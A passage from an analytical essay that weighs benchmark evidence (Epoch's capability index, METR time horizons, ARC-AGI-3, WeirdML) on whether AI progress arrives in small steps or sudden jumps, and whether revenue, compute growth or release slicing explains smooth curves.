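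The figure of 4.3 months is less precise than it looks, because Epoch recalculates the scale as new tests and models arrive. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166, three points less than the November figure. GPT-4 scored 126 in Epoch's data of early September and 122 in the later version used by Globaia, a data-visualisation group. The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 stay fixed, so both changes stretch the scale. If everything above GPT-5 stretched in proportion, the trend would now be nearly 17 points a year, and a five-point step would equal 3.6 months. Subtracting Lee's 166 from 174 would be a worse mistake, because it gives almost seven months, part of which comes only from the change of scale. Each score also has an uncertainty range about six points wide, so a difference of a point or two between models may not be real.

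### A step in time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures capability in a more natural unit, human working time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on mostly software tasks and defined a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. The best models of March 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. That is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. METR's own estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months.

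The one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so they can't show whether a model can do 27 hours of work, as METR (2026) explained in a February progress report. METR had already added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in an earlier update, after which its measured trend became much faster. *METR Time Horizons* describes a change from doubling every seven months to increasing tenfold every year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months. The November set adds more tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that METR estimated how long people would need for them.

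*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those human times as large as the usual difference between people would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But if only the times for the new, long tasks are wrong, the 27-hour horizon might really be 12 or 62 hours, and the doubling time between the two end points could be anywhere from 3.4 to 5.6 months.

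Even with reliable numbers, measuring a step in hours can be very misleading. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has true intervals, where one more unit always represents the same amount of improvement. His example is Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, which came out ten weeks later with a horizon of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that one release was a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

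Measured in months of progress, the same release looks ordinary. An increase from 293 to 719 minutes is 1.3 doublings, or 4.7 months at 3.6 months per doubling. On the Epoch index, Opus 4.6 gained five points over Opus 4.5, or 4.3 months. The step looks very different on the two scales but comes to almost the same amount of time, because the conversion measures each step against the trend on the same scale. The conversion doesn't answer Lewis's objection, though. If the tests changed in kind partway through, the trend could bend for reasons unrelated to the models.

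Benchmark progress may also overstate progress in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates of AI time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A constant ratio wouldn't affect the size of a step in months, but Naam reports that the gap is growing, so four months on the benchmark trend may be a smaller advance for the people using the model.

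### The leap on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently models learn unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but frontier models scored under 1 percent. Eight months later, Mowshowitz reported a score of 79 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Anyone following only this test would conclude that AI had suddenly gained a new ability.

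Part of the leap comes from the shape of the scoring curve. In Epoch's formula, a model that improves by one unit with each release will score 2, 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98 percent on a test of medium difficulty. The score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, although the model improves steadily. On a narrow test, which separates models sharply, the whole sequence takes only a few months. Designers also tend to publish a test while models are still failing it, so the recorded scores begin just before the steep part of the curve.

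The S-shape doesn't explain the whole pattern. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7 percent in September, on the same standard setup as Fable 5.2's 79. If the formula fits this test, models gained at least five units between March and September and less than one between September and November. Progress really was faster in the first half year, probably because developers started working on this kind of task once a test for it existed. That gain took more than one release, since *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, already led the test easily.

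The higher score in EconoTimes' headline comes from the same model with a setup adapted to OpenAI's products. Changing the setup added 37 points, more than twice the gain between September and November.

A combined index has the opposite weakness, because gains and losses on separate tests cancel out. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra's hallucination rate (how often it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know) had fallen from 92 to 51 percent and its results on a test of economically valuable tasks had got worse. On Epoch's index, the same release gained four points, or 3.4 months of progress. An average could also hide a sudden gain in one dangerous skill, so anyone who wants warning of that skill has to follow a separate test of it.

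Researchers' incentives may also make benchmark progress look smoother than it is. A team can publish a paper or announce a model as soon as it beats the record by a little, so on a closely watched test, somebody usually reports a small gain before anyone makes a large one. This incentive is absent for abilities that no test yet measures. On this argument, smooth curves reflect competition on benchmarks and are weak evidence about the final advance to full generality.

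Progress may stay gradual if the last steps before full generality attract at least as many people looking for small gains, on whatever general measure they can find, as earlier steps did. But this depends on the decisive ability lying in a crowded field, and Yudkowsky doubts that it will. Benchmark design also makes the steps harder to measure, because designers want tests on which current models score neither zero nor full marks. Lewis points out that new benchmarks covering a wider range of difficulty could hide an acceleration, and that narrower ones could hide a slowdown.

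### Slicing and smoothing

The table lists every model that set a new record on the Epoch index from GPT-4 to June 2026, using scores from early September 2026. The last column converts each gain into time at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Date | New record | Months since last record | Points gained | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | | | |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 11.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
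| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 2.8 | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
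| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

After o1, a new record came every seven weeks on average and added 1.8 points. The largest gain was worth less than three months of progress. These steps are very small, but much of that is because there were so many releases. If we count only OpenAI's numbered generations, GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6, the same progress appears as two gains of 24 and about 16 points, worth 20 and 14 months of progress.

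Slicing means dividing the same progress among more releases. The size of a public step is the pace of progress multiplied by the time between releases, so at 14 points a year, releasing every seven weeks instead of annually cuts the steps from 14 points to about two. Lewis imagines a laboratory that could release one extremely strong model or split the same advance into a hundred small upgrades. On a chart that counts how often the record changes, the hundred upgrades would look like an unprecedented burst of progress. Epoch guards against this by also fitting its trends to daily values interpolated between releases.

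For the argument to hold, smoothing must mean that sales lead developers to build intermediate systems they would not otherwise have built. Public scores can't distinguish this from slicing, in which a developer finishes one model and sells weakened versions of it one after another, because both would produce the same chart of scores over time. Christiano himself said that the size of the steps depends on arbitrary release decisions.

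To separate the two, an outsider would need dates and scores for successive internal models, including those that never went on sale. If products keep the steps small, the gains between internal models should shrink as sales grow. The best-documented internal step, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, was several releases' worth of progress, and it came while Anthropic's revenue was growing fastest. This single case is weak evidence against the claim that products keep the steps small.

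Competition also divides progress into smaller steps. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who called Fable 5 the biggest step up he had felt since Opus 4.5. It gave Anthropic's customers a gain of 4.8 points, or about four months of progress, over Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released twelve days earlier. But it raised the industry's record by less than a point, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had already covered most of that distance in April.

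The table has one irregularity. The first two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, raised the record by 12.7 points in six months, which would have taken about two years at the earlier pace of 6 points a year. This is the closest thing to a discontinuity since GPT-4, and OpenAI was already earning billions from ChatGPT when it happened.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a one-off jump at this point on three of four measures, followed by a trend two to three times as fast as before. Lewis thinks part of this change may be an artefact of the newer benchmarks. Many benchmarks released from 2024 onward test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do well, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do.

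### Other causes of a smooth curve

A developer that multiplies its computing power by the same factor every year may get a smooth capability curve whether or not it has customers. Globaia puts the growth of AI computing at fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings. If this growth caused all the progress and every doubling added the same amount, 6 points per doubling would account for the whole 14-point annual trend.

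Estimates of growth in computing depend on what they count. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists growth of 2.6 times a year for compute capacity and four times for Anthropic's spending on it. At 6 points per doubling, growth of 2.6 times would add only about 8 points a year to the index. The explanation can be tested because it predicts that the index's rise will slow soon after growth in computing slows, even while revenue keeps climbing.

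Customers now pay for part of this computing, so the two explanations overlap. They differ over whether the money has to come from customers. If steady growth in computing is enough, the same chips bought by a rich parent company or a government would produce much the same curve.

The years before AI earned much money are a natural comparison. Epoch AI has extended its index back to December 2021 and finds steady progress of about 8 points a year until April 2024. That period includes 2022, when OpenAI's revenue was only about $28 million. Epoch warns that its estimates before 2023 are highly uncertain, and very few models from that time have scores. Progress in 2023 doesn't support the smoothing argument either. OpenAI's revenue grew roughly seventyfold between 2022 and the end of 2023, but GPT-4 held the record for almost a year, until a later model beat it by a third of a point. The revenue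 may have paid for later models, but progress didn't come in a steady series of small steps while sales were growing fastest.

Shared methods can smooth the record as well. Within six months of o1-mini, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had all released reasoning models, and DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.7, three points above o1-mini. A Chinese hedge fund was financing DeepSeek at the time, so DeepSeek could follow o1-mini without depending on sales. Globaia counts twelve times that the record passed from one laboratory to another. When several companies are this close, a pause or a leap at one of them hardly shows in the record.

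AI's growing role in AI research tends to make steps larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimates Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Fable 5.2 gained five points in 2.2 months, which is also about twice the usual pace, though a single interval is weak evidence. If the doubling lasts, developers will have to release twice as often, about every three and a half weeks, to keep public steps at their recent size.

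### Coding against mathematics

Comparing a skill that earns a lot of money with one that earns little could show whether products keep progress smooth. Coding agents bring in billions of dollars, while research mathematicians are a tiny market, so if customers keep progress in small steps, mathematics should advance in larger jumps than coding. Go, a game with hardly any commercial value, fits this prediction. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky noted that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it added very little to existing AI technology.

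The dated scores for language models don't show the same pattern. Epoch built a separate index from several mathematics benchmarks, and the best fit was a jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by faster progress. The same was true of the general index and of METR's tasks, which are mostly software. Lewis thinks the mathematics index bends less, if anything, than the general one, though he admits he may be seeing what he wants to see.

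More recent figures are too few to measure jumpiness. Lee scores GPT-6 Astra at 170 in mathematics, a record, and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, so scores there can no longer jump. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark covering eleven valuable fields but finds it weak at software engineering. A jump in one subject's record may therefore mean only that the company strongest in that subject has just released a model.

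All of these are mathematics tests, and no dated series of results exists for mathematics research, which is a different task. The hundreds of results that OpenAI posted in October 2026 came from an unreleased model and amount to a single data point, with almost nothing before it to extrapolate from.

A longer record might not settle the question, because revenue from programmers pays for the same general model that learns mathematics. Computers can check answers in both programming and mathematics, so developers train both skills with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. Companies also compete to solve famous problems for prestige, so a subject with few customers can still attract a lot of research.

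Whether a computer can check the answers seems to matter more to capability progress than whether anybody pays for them. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Epoch's Kelly Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on its own work tasks. Companies pay people well for this kind of judgment, but that market hasn't brought models up to the level they reach on problems a computer can check.

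WeirdML may be the best available test of a skill that AI companies don't sell. It is a set of unusual machine-learning problems that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Of Epoch's four measures, only WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. Progress on it was smoother than on the skills customers pay for, the opposite of what should happen if profitable products keep progress in small steps. But Epoch had only about a year of scores from before the reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a change in the trend.
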